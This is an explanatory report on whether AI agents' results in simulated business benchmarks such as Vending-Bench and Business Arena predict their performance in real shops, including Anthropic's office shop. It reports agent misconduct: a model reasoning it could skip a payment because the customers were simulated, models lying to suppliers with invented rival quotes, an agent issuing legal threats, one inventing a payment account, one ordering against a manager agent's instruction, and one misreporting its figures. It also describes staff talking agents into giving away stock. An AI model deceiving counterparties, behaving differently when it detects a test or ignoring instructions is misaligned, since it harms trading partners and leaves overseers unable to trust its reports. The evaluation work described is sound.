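# Do AI agents' results in simulated businesses carry over to real markets?

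## What it means for a simulated business result to hold in a real market

In a simulated business benchmark, an AI model runs a firm that exists only in software. The model orders stock, sets prices and answers email, a program works out how customers and suppliers respond, and the score is mostly the money left at the end. In *Vending-Bench*, an early example by Backlund and Petersson (2025), the model runs a single vending machine and starts with $500 in cash. Others followed, and *AutoVend* (2026), itself a test of this kind, lists simulations of an online store, a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of up to four online stores with one warehouse. Such scores are useful outside the simulation only if they predict something about trade with real people, and an early comparison gave reason to doubt that they do.

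Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. In their simulation, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with a mean net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs. In the spring of 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a later Claude model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the first month, presents the shop as the logical next step after the simulation. The shop lost money, even though its set-up was close to the simulation's. On the podcast Latent Space, Backlund recalled that the team used almost the same code and replaced the simulated parts.

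The contrast is a weak test of the simulation. The real shop used a different model, and its customers were Anthropic employees who, Anthropic reports, immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. There was also only one real shop. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of five runs, and its worst run ended at $476, so one loss in a real shop would not be surprising even if the simulation were perfect. One has to define what carrying over means before asking whether the results carried over.

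### Agents, harnesses and two kinds of validity

Backlund and Petersson use "agent" to mean a program that lets a large language model (a system that produces text) take actions on its own to complete a task. The simplest agent is a loop in which the model reads what has happened so far, calls a tool such as email or web search, reads the result and calls another. The software around the model, called the harness, consists of the instructions, the tools, the memory and the rules for what the model receives at each step. In most Vending-Bench runs, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of its own history and had to keep notes on anything older. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they keep their harness simple to avoid favouring any model, but said they may have favoured one by accident.

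A benchmark is a standard test that gives every model the same task and scoring rule. Its external validity is the degree to which its results hold in another setting, here a real market. The harness, the software that runs the test, can reduce external validity by itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of rules that cut a run short. When most failures come from the cut-off, a small difference in efficiency can look like a large difference in ability. Vending-Bench ended each run after 2,000 messages, a limit real shops don't have, so a model that used fewer messages per day got more days to trade. OpenAI's o3-mini got up to 222 days.

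Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and simulated-business benchmarks are described as measuring different things. Backlund and Petersson present their benchmark as a test of long-term coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly over a very long task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short page on the benchmark's successor, adds running a business profitably to the description. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) use the broader term "business intelligence" for *Business Arena*, in which an agent runs a simulated cross-border shop. These differences matter for transfer because a vending simulation could be an excellent test of coherence and still be a poor guide to profit, since a coherent agent can misjudge its customers in the same way for a year.

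### Levels, rankings and conduct

People who say that a simulated result "transfers" may mean any of three things. Transfer of levels means that real profit matches simulated profit. Transfer of rankings means that the model that does better in the simulation also does better in reality. Transfer of conduct means that the agent behaves the same way in both, for instance by paying the refunds it owes and telling suppliers the truth. A result can transfer in one of these senses and fail badly in another, as an invented example shows. Three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each run the same shop for a year, once in simulation and once in reality.

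| Model | Simulated profit | Real profit | When simulated customers ask for a discount | When real customers ask for a discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $5,000 | $400 | refuses | often agrees |
| Birch | $3,000 | $150 | refuses | often agrees |
| Cedar | $1,000 | −$200 | refuses | nearly always agrees |

The simulation ranks all three models correctly, but its dollar figures are far off, and it misrepresents how the models behave. A company that only wanted to pick the best of the three could have relied on it. An investor who trusted Ash's simulated $5,000 would have chosen badly, and anyone who certified the models as hard bargainers would have been wrong.

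*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes safety factors for simulations of this sort, small where researchers have validated the simulation well and larger where it models something complex. Correcting the levels in the example would take a factor of 12.5 for Ash and 20 for Birch. No factor works for Cedar, because dividing a profit by a positive number cannot turn it into a loss.

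The claim that simulated rankings carry over looks more modest, and it has some support from robotics, where researchers have compared simulated and real trials for longer. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that simulated scores have tracked real ones for robots that navigate buildings by sight. Results are mixed for robots that handle objects, presumably because handling depends more on how the surroundings respond. If so, running a shop is more like handling objects, since almost everything a shop earns depends on how other people respond. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a statistical method that estimates real performance by combining many simulated robot trials with a few paired real ones. Where the simulated outcomes predicted the real ones poorly, the extra simulated trials made the estimate no more precise than the real trials alone. Even a large number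 of simulated shop results could likewise be of little use for forecasting without real shop results to pair them with.

### The gap between two decision processes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a formal account of this from robotics and treat the simulation and the real world as two Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process mathematically describes a situation in which an agent acts step by step. It has a set of states (how much stock there is, how much cash, what the customers want), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. The agent's policy, π, is how it chooses actions from what it observes.

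For a shop that trades for T days, let r₁ to r_T be the profit of each day. Expected profit is then the average, over everything that might happen, of the same sum in each world:

P_sim(π) = E_sim[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

P_real(π) = E_real[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The gap is the difference between them:

G(π) = P_sim(π) − P_real(π)

A positive G means that the simulation flatters the agent. In the example G is $4,600 for Ash, $2,850 for Birch and $1,200 for Cedar. Levels transfer when G is close to zero for every model. Rankings need less, as a line of algebra shows for any two models A and B:

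P_real(A) − P_real(B) = [P_sim(A) − P_sim(B)] − [G(A) − G(B)]

A model's simulated lead over a rival holds in a real market only if it is larger than the extra amount by which the simulation overstated that model's profit. A simulation that overstated every model's profit by $10,000 would still rank them all correctly. Ash led Birch by $2,000 in simulation, but the simulation overstated Ash's profit by $1,750 more than Birch's, so Ash's real lead was $250. If the simulation had overstated Ash's profit by $5,000, Ash's real profit would have been zero and Birch would have overtaken it.

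These equations count only money, so they leave out the agent's conduct. But Liu and colleagues define the gap for any measure, so one can replace profit with, say, the share of justified refund requests that the agent pays. An agent may have a small gap on one measure and a large gap on the other.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to four kinds of difference between the simulated and real worlds, which they call observation, action, transition and reward. Each has a simple equivalent in running a shop.

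Observation covers what the agent can see. The Vending-Bench agent receives a notice every morning of what sold the day before. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase of its office shop, an employee reported seeing several people take items from the refrigerator without paying. The agent had no way to trace the thieves. Differences in observation can also change how models rank. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which five models called software tools, first from English instructions and then from Chinese ones. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5 ranked fourth of the five in English and first in Chinese.

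Action covers what the agent can do. In Vending-Bench it orders goods by emailing the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. In the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic withheld a payment interface so the agent had to check with a human before buying anything. Larger projects need more human help. When Andon Labs had an agent open a boutique in San Francisco in 2026, people signed the lease and helped with permits, according to Petersson's remarks in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

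Transition is how the world responds to an agent's actions. Vending-Bench calculates each day's sales with a formula based mainly on a product's usual sales, a reference price and its price elasticity (the percentage change in units sold for a one per cent change in price). The formula doesn't include haggling, but real customers can haggle. Anthropic employees used the company's Slack to talk the agent selling to them into giving them numerous discount codes and some free goods.

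The reward is the measure of success, which in Vending-Bench is net worth, with unsold stock valued at its wholesale price. The office shop's steepest loss came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and then offered them for less than it had paid. Under Vending-Bench's rule, the cubes would have kept their full value while they went unsold, but a real owner gets only what somebody will pay for them. Business Arena is stricter and marks leftover stock down to a salvage value.

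The four kinds of mismatch overlap. For example, a theft that the agent doesn't notice involves both transition, because the stock changes, and observation, because the agent doesn't see the change. Liu and colleagues note that a mismatch in reward can follow from mismatches in the other three. Their scheme lists where to look for mismatches but does not predict the size or sign of G. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises an experiment on retail customer-service tasks that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

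G is harder to measure than to define, partly because the simulated and real results must use the same measure. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent, but the café's published profit chart leaves out fixed costs. That profit figure and a simulated net worth are different kinds of quantity, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful gap. A simulator can also miss even a simple physical outcome, such as how a light behaves, and a shop has many more outcomes to record. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real runs of agents that control smart homes. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, while a camera in the room recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second.

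### What the parties claim

Pan and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, argue that a live business is "an unsuitable first test". An agent's mistakes there can waste real capital, mislead customers or break regulations, and nobody can undo the losses. Runs by different models also can't be compared, because nobody can keep the market the same for each one. They therefore built a simulation, Business Arena, from real data. Its products, supplier offers and delivery times come from listings on Alibaba.com, and its tariffs and demand cycles come from outside records. To check that high scores reflect competent decisions, they also compare using the arena's mechanisms as intended with neglecting or misusing them. They present the simulation as a first step, and object to live businesses only as the place to start testing.

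Andon Labs, which built the best-known vending simulation, now puts more weight on real deployments. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk that shares the benchmark's name, Petersson (2026) argues that synthetic environments give an imperfect signal and that future evaluations should draw on real operations, because a perfect imitation of real customers is practically impossible and a model may act differently once it recognises a simulation. A slide that AI Engineer (2026) published from the talk shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. Petersson grants that real shops have their own weakness, since each incident happens once and nobody can run a million copies of a business to see how often it recurs. He proposes an "environment fork", which copies a real deployment with its whole history and continues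 the copy in simulation as many times as needed. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company does not run shops for retail profit and that its founders use what goes wrong to improve their benchmarks.

Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that it is very hard to forecast how agents will fare in the real world, and that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". Its office shop, run by an AI agent, had exposed staff to a variety of unexpected situations. In one, a vote on a name for a second AI agent, meant to be the shop's chief executive, ended with the shopkeeping agent announcing that a human employee had won the chief executive job. Anthropic did not conclude from the shop's early losses that agents cannot run a shop. Its first report blamed many of the mistakes on a limited harness, and by the end of the second phase,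 with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

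## How the simulated firms work and what agents earn in them

The vending machine in Vending-Bench is the simplest of the simulated firms, and one day of its trading shows what an agent does in them.

### A day at the vending machine

In the first version, from February 2025, the machine has four rows of three slots, two rows for small items and two for large ones. The agent starts each day with its sales notice and any new email. It can read and send email, search the web, check its money and look up what is in storage. For physical jobs it relies on a sub-agent, a second model with its own tools that stands in for a human helper or a robot. The main agent tells the sub-agent in plain English to fill the machine, change a price or empty the cash box, and can ask it afterwards what it did.

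Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5, 25 or 75 minutes or by five hours, depending on the tool. An agent with nothing left to do can skip to the next morning. The demand formula runs once a day, with adjustments for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer. The business also pays a $2 fee each day. If the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, it is bankrupt and the run ends.

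Restocking takes longer than a day. The agent searches for wholesalers and emails one, and overnight OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a reply in the wholesaler's name, using facts about the real company from the web. The goods arrive a few days after they are ordered, and the agent gets another email when they do. In one message from its richest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that its remaining 46 units of Red Bull would last about a week, because it was selling six or seven a day. It ordered 60 more at $1.95 each, for $117. It had also worked out that sales rose at weekends, a pattern the designers had put into the formula.

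Backlund and Petersson kept the tasks simple so that a failure would point to a loss of coherence over time rather than a lack of knowledge.

### The first results

Nine models played five runs each. A typical run used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the most money on average, $2,218, followed by o3-mini with $907 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with $594. Four models finished with less on average than the $500 they started with, including GPT-4o with $335.

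One person with no prior knowledge of the task also played for five hours, using the same tools through a chat window. This player reached day 67 with $844.05, which would have been third place. The player haggled over prices, tried a wide range of products and looked up sales statistics, but did not notice that sales were higher on some weekdays than others.

Total gains alone don't give a clear comparison with o3-mini, because players got different numbers of days under the message limit. The human gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5 a day. Based on the published averages, o3-mini gained $407 in roughly 107 days, or less than $4 a day. One beginner's single attempt is also weak evidence of how well people in general would do.

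Net worth was also a generous measure because it included unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it could have refilled the machine from storage. Much of its net worth was a growing stock of unsold snacks and soft drinks.

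Most of the runs that collapsed began with the same small mistake. The agent told the sub-agent to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in the order confirmation. The goods sometimes didn't arrive until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but several models treated the error as a crisis.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent searched for a support team that did not exist and then announced that the business had closed. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory only once, before an order arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent daily threats, which progressed from 30 days' notice of legal action to one second's notice and a demand for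 $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and sat idle for hundreds of messages, then began to narrate its situation as a story. While doing so, it reread an old email, noticed the date, restocked the machine and made some sales.

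The evidence doesn't support limited memory as the cause of the collapses. If a full memory were the cause, sales should have stopped around when the memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after that point, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before it. Across the models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their own history did worse than those that could see less.

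Backlund and Petersson also varied the business itself, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. When the agent paid a daily fee of $5 for its location, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, and the agent then tended to skip from one day to the next without working. How much the agent worked in this simulation therefore depended partly on its rent, which makes the result harder to apply to a real business with different costs.

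### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since replaced this version with Vending-Bench 2, which draws on problems the company's real vending machines ran into. According to Andon Labs, some suppliers now try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or luring it with one offer and switching to a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

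Two changes to the rules fix weaknesses of the first version. Every run now lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, so all models get the same time to trade. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock adds nothing to it. The agent's instructions include a warning that unrealised profits don't count.

A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which is long even for an agent test. A slide from Petersson's talk, published by AI Engineer, lists Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other tests on the slide, including software repair and web browsing, at 175 or fewer.

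In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The next day, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol took second place with an average of $14,428, while Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Newer models did not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422.

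The top-ranked models mostly no longer collapse as models did in the first version. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Earnings now depend more on buying well than on avoiding collapse. This makes the score a better measure of commercial skill, but it also makes the score depend more on how the simulated suppliers behave.

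Running the model for a simulated year also costs $810 in provider fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. The $810 is a noticeable expense for a business that earns $15,000 a year, and it would turn a profit of a few hundred dollars into a loss.

### The $63,000 yardstick

These balances often appear alongside a much larger figure. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average. Andon Labs calculated this figure, rather than taking it from actual play, by estimating that a good strategy could earn about $206 a day for 302 days of the year.

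The estimate shows how much an operator who finds good suppliers and stocks the right products might earn in the simulated market. It is weaker evidence of how well people would do. The one human result, from the first version, was well below the best model's average, while the estimate, calculated for the second version, is far above every model's average. Neither figure measures what an experienced vending operator would earn under the same rules, which is the comparison that would matter to a company thinking of handing its machines over to an agent.

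The best score has risen fairly steadily, by about $822 per month of model releases according to Andon Labs' fitted line. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. The line only describes past releases, though, and GPT-6 Astra alone beat the previous best average by more than $4,000.

### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench 2 the agent deals with customers and suppliers but has no rivals. In Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents know their rivals are AI systems but not which model runs which machine, because the agents go by human names.

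The table sets five models' Arena results beside their averages when they ran the machine alone.

| Model | Alone | In Arena | Arena games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | one round, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | one round, July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | average of four, September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | average of four, September 2026 |
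| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | average of four, September 2026 |

All five agents earned less with competitors nearby, from 12% less for Opus 5.5 to about 37% less for Opus 5. A real vending machine usually has a shop or another machine near it, so the solo scores probably overstate what the same agent would earn in a real location, even if the simulation were otherwise accurate.

The agents' ranking also changed when they competed. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol comfortably when each ran alone, but finished slightly behind it in July's contest, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a distant third at about $3,200. Grok 4.7 led Opus 5.5 by $1,302 when each ran alone and trailed it by $164 in Arena. These reversals are small and rest on very few games, so they may be luck. Andon Labs treats the September games as agreeing with the solo results, and GPT-6 Sol did win clearly in both. But if adding two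 vending machines to the same simulation can change the ranking of closely matched agents, there is little reason to expect that ranking to hold in a real market.

The balances also don't show how the agents earned the money. All three September models lied to suppliers, for example by inventing lower quotes from other suppliers.

### Business Arena

An agent running a vending machine mainly decides what to stock and at what price. The agent in Business Arena has a harder job, running a cross-border shop that sells to other businesses in a marketplace with competing sellers. Before opening, it chooses a line of goods, decides whether to buy opening stock and applies for the approvals its target markets require. Selling without approval brings substantial fines.

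Each day the agent can study the market, change prices, order goods, buy advertising and answer buyers' questions. When the agent ends the day, the program simulates buyers choosing among all the sellers and competitors adjusting their prices and advertising. It also advances shipments and deducts the shop's running costs. On some days it introduces a new tariff, a shipping disruption or a change in what suppliers charge. Leaving money idle is expensive because the shop pays a fixed overhead every day, but so is careless buying, because unsold goods incur storage fees.

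Pan and colleagues hide the true level of demand from the agent and give it clues of varying quality. A festival calendar lists the dates of holidays. Google search trends arrive late, so the agent has to compare them with earlier patterns to judge whether interest is rising. Early signs of a market event may be only rumours, so the agent has to check them against other public evidence. The agent has more than 60 tools and can write its own programs to automate the shop, but it cannot access the code or database that runs the market.

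Pan and colleagues tested 15 models. Mean final net worth ranged from $20,856 for the weakest to $188,488 for the strongest. The strongest models more than doubled their capital, but 51% of all runs lost money, and only four models avoided a loss in every trial. The weaker models left capital unused, gave away their profit margins or broke the compliance rules. Models that earned similar amounts sometimes used quite different strategies. Some sold selectively at high margins, while others operated more like wholesalers, with thin margins and fast turnover.

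The arena also has a firmer standard for good play than the $63,000 for Vending-Bench 2. Pan and colleagues wrote trading strategies as fixed programs and ran them in the same market. The best one updates its estimate of demand after each batch of sales and uses it to set prices, advertising and orders. It earned more than twice the best model's average, which means more than $377,000.

The strategies use only information that the agents could also have found, which makes the comparison fairer. But the people who wrote them had designed the market and knew what kinds of mechanism it contained, an advantage that a trader entering a real market doesn't have. The result is good evidence that the agents missed a lot of money they could have made in the arena, but not that a human trader would have found it.

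### The other simulated firms

Another Alibaba group built a test that shares many features with this one but produced a noticeably different ranking. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ¥100,000 to run up to four online stores on a simulated Chinese marketplace over the calendar year 2026. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers come from data on Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall platforms. Roughly a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent.

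The working day in this simulation has 600 minutes, and looking up information takes time, just as acting does. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes and opening a store takes an hour. A message takes 30 minutes whether it goes to one supplier or to ten, so an agent that writes to suppliers one at a time can use up its day on 20 emails.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models, turning ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both negotiating and avoiding fraud, but ranked near the middle on earnings. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Few learned from experience. In 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on.

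Vending-Bench 2 reverses the E-Commerce Bench ranking of two of these models, with Opus 4.7 averaging $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619. The reversal may not mean much, because the two tests use different harnesses and the vending gap isn't large compared with the variation between runs. But GPT-5.6 Sol leads by a wide margin on E-Commerce Bench. Each ranking could be right for its own kind of shop, but they can't both measure a general ability to run a business that a company could use to choose between the models.

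Earnings are even harder to compare across simulations. The best average result is 31 times the opening stake in Vending-Bench 2 and 14 times in E-Commerce Bench, while the leaders in Business Arena a little more than doubled their stake. The tests used different models, but their designers also chose different stakes, fees and levels of demand. A vending agent that starts with $500 and a machine it didn't have to buy can multiply its money many times without being an exceptional trader.

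Fan and colleagues compare their test with several others. In MerchantBench, by Shi and colleagues, the agent runs an online shop, and in RetailBench, by Zhang and colleagues, it runs a supermarket. In YC-Bench, by He and colleagues, it runs a start-up whose clients behave according to fixed rules. The table lists the main differences and includes both versions of Vending-Bench for reference.

| Simulated firm | What the agent runs | Length of a run | Approximate steps per run | Real data | Can it negotiate with suppliers? |
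|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | a vending machine | varies, up to 222 days | up to 2,000 | names of products and suppliers only | yes |
| Vending-Bench 2 | a vending machine | one year | 3,000–6,000 | names of products and suppliers only | yes |
| E-Commerce Bench | up to four online stores | one year | 1,000–4,000 | products and suppliers | yes |
| MerchantBench | an online shop | one year | 700 | yes | no |
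| RetailBench | a supermarket | 180 days | 1,000 | yes | no |
| YC-Bench | a start-up | one year | 500 | no | no |

Other simulations model businesses that aren't shops. In CEO-Bench, which Pan and colleagues mention among earlier work, the agent runs a company that sells software subscriptions.

In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers and provides the figures for prices and demand. The agent can haggle freely, but two identical offers may get different answers. MerchantBench and RetailBench use data on real products and behave the same way each time, but their suppliers don't bargain. Fan and colleagues try to combine bargaining with repeatability. In their test, a fixed program decides what price a supplier will accept, and a language model only puts the decision into words. That makes it easier to attribute a difference in profit to the agent, but it doesn't make the supplier's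 decisions realistic, because a repeatable rule can still be unlike anything a real supplier would do.

"Real data" in the table means that the designers used real records to build the market, not that anyone checked the market's results against a real firm. Fan and colleagues compare the tests on features such as negotiation, adversarial parties and open code, but not on whether results match those of a live business. Their own test is the only one with every feature on their list.

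Andon Labs is in the best position to compare simulated and real results, because it runs vending machines in both settings. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it reported seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than $14,000 in total sales. That figure is sales rather than profit, so it can't be compared with a final balance in the simulation. The company now also scores agents on real profit in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses that agents had started there were showing a loss.

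## What happened when agents ran real shops, vending machines and a café

Agents have been running physical shops since March 2025. The first shop is still the best match for a simulation because it used nearly the same software.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first phase of Project Vend ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Нейросеть за прилавком*, 2026). Backlund and Petersson wanted to try their simulation in real life but expected vandals to damage a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, already a customer, for space. They told Latent Space that the first version took about three days to build.

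The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff nicknamed Claudius, had much the same job as in the simulation. It was told to make a profit by stocking a vending machine with popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, send email and change prices. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and answered questions for free, roughly as the sub-agent did in Vending-Bench. The main addition was that customers could write to the agent directly on Slack.

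Customers used Slack to ask for unusual items, and those requests drove most of the business's activity. Backlund said the team had instead expected the agent to study its sales, reorder the snacks that sold well and test new ones. Customers in Vending-Bench could only buy or not buy, so the simulation had tested little of what the agent spent its time on in the real business.

Anthropic credits the agent with some competent work. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started taking pre-orders after another employee suggested it. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after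 a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave discounts freely and sold the metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money over the month.

Most of this looks very different from the collapses in Vending-Bench, where agents misread a late delivery, treated it as a crisis and stopped trading. But the office agent had one similar episode. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, decided it had all been an April Fool's joke and went back to work. Anthropic does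 not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

The episode lasted about a day, and the steepest loss came from the metal cubes. The Vending-Bench results gave reason to expect that an agent would break down at some point, but much less reason to expect that an agent working normally would sell goods below cost.

Customers paid real money for real goods in this shop, but the two companies provided much of its business environment. The customers worked for the company that had made the model, which also provided the space. The email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs stood in for the wholesalers. The goods were not locked up, so the shop trusted customers to pay by phone. People placed the agent's orders for it. Vedomosti considers this precaution justified because the agent tried several times to make deals that are illegal in the United States.

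### Newer models and stricter procedures

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the shop while it was running, so the second phase has no exact starting date. By the time Anthropic reported on it in December 2025, they had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They had also added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London. They did not train a model specifically to run shops.

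Several of the new tools dealt with mistakes from the first phase. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell below cost by accident. It could send payment links and collect the money before it ordered anything. A web browser let it check prices and delivery times, and a customer database kept track of orders. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent served customers poorly when many wrote at once, so Andon Labs also split the agent into parallel copies that shared some memory.

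The shopkeeping agent also got a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which the founders had instructed to put profit first. Both agents used the same underlying model, and they tended to persuade each other to be lenient. Cash refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Cash's management.

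Anthropic gives more credit to procedure. The agent now had to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic also considers a third agent a success, partly because its job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's. It designed and ordered clothing and other merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes did, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them itself.

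These are the judgements of people who watched the shop. Nobody ran two shops at the same time, one with the procedures and one without. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

Profits did improve, but on a small scale. Anthropic's chart, in which loss-making weeks become rare, combines all the locations, so a good week in one city could hide a bad week in another. Anthropic also conceded that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. In one message, Cash congratulated the shopkeeper on revenue of $408.75, which it put at 208% of target. It also reported revenue of $2,649.20 for the quarter so far, against a goal of $15,000. Cash then got the remaining gap wrong by about $64, so it would be unwise to rely on an agent's own business figures without checking them.

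Petersson was much more positive by June 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine had done so well that it became a bit boring, and that he no longer thought humans could do much better. Testing that claim would require a person to run the same machine under the same conditions. Petersson also has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company now offers its agent platform to other businesses. He may be right simply because a small shop in an office with free drinks gives a good manager little room to do better.

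People still did a lot of the work in this phase. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, checked each purchase and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers. The purchase checks later became looser, and by the spring of 2026, Backlund told Latent Space, the agents could buy from Amazon by operating a computer. In one case the shopkeeper completed an order before reading a message from Cash telling it not to.

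### The wider fleet and the Wall Street Journal's machine

Andon Labs had meanwhile put machines in other offices. The seven it counted in August 2025 had served more than 500 people, and six different language models had run them. Their sales totaled $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, so none of them could have earned much. Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

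Staff help made these results better than the agents would have achieved alone. In one promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 accepted $40 for goods that it later estimated would cost it about $493,000. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. A person also had to complete each purchase and could stop a ruinous order. Nobody in Vending-Bench steps in like this. An unsupervised agent that kept its promises would have gone bankrupt many times over, so the fleet's modest losses understate what the same agents would have lost without help.

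The customers had the opposite effect on the results. At most locations, they tried to fool the agent several times a day, because people at AI companies enjoy doing it. Andon Labs valued this as free safety testing and accepted that it might make the machines less realistic. Nobody has measured whether the unusually hostile customers affected the results more than the unusually helpful supervisors did.

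In November 2025 Anthropic moved the experiment outside its own staff, to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. The reporter who hosted the machine opened her account, republished by To Vima, with a mock résumé that listed the agent's three weeks of experience and its now bankrupt business. The Hebrew version in Globes, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, describes the machine as a cabinet with a large fridge and a touchscreen. It had no sensors or locks, only an improvised camera overhead. The reporter stocked it by hand and recorded what was inside.

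At first a person had to approve every order the agent placed, but later it could make single purchases of up to $80 by itself. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, as Anthropic's own shop had in its first phase. The agent kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Then the newspaper let in almost 70 journalists, who talked it into giving away nearly all its stock. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that within three weeks the agent had lost more than the $1,000 it started with.

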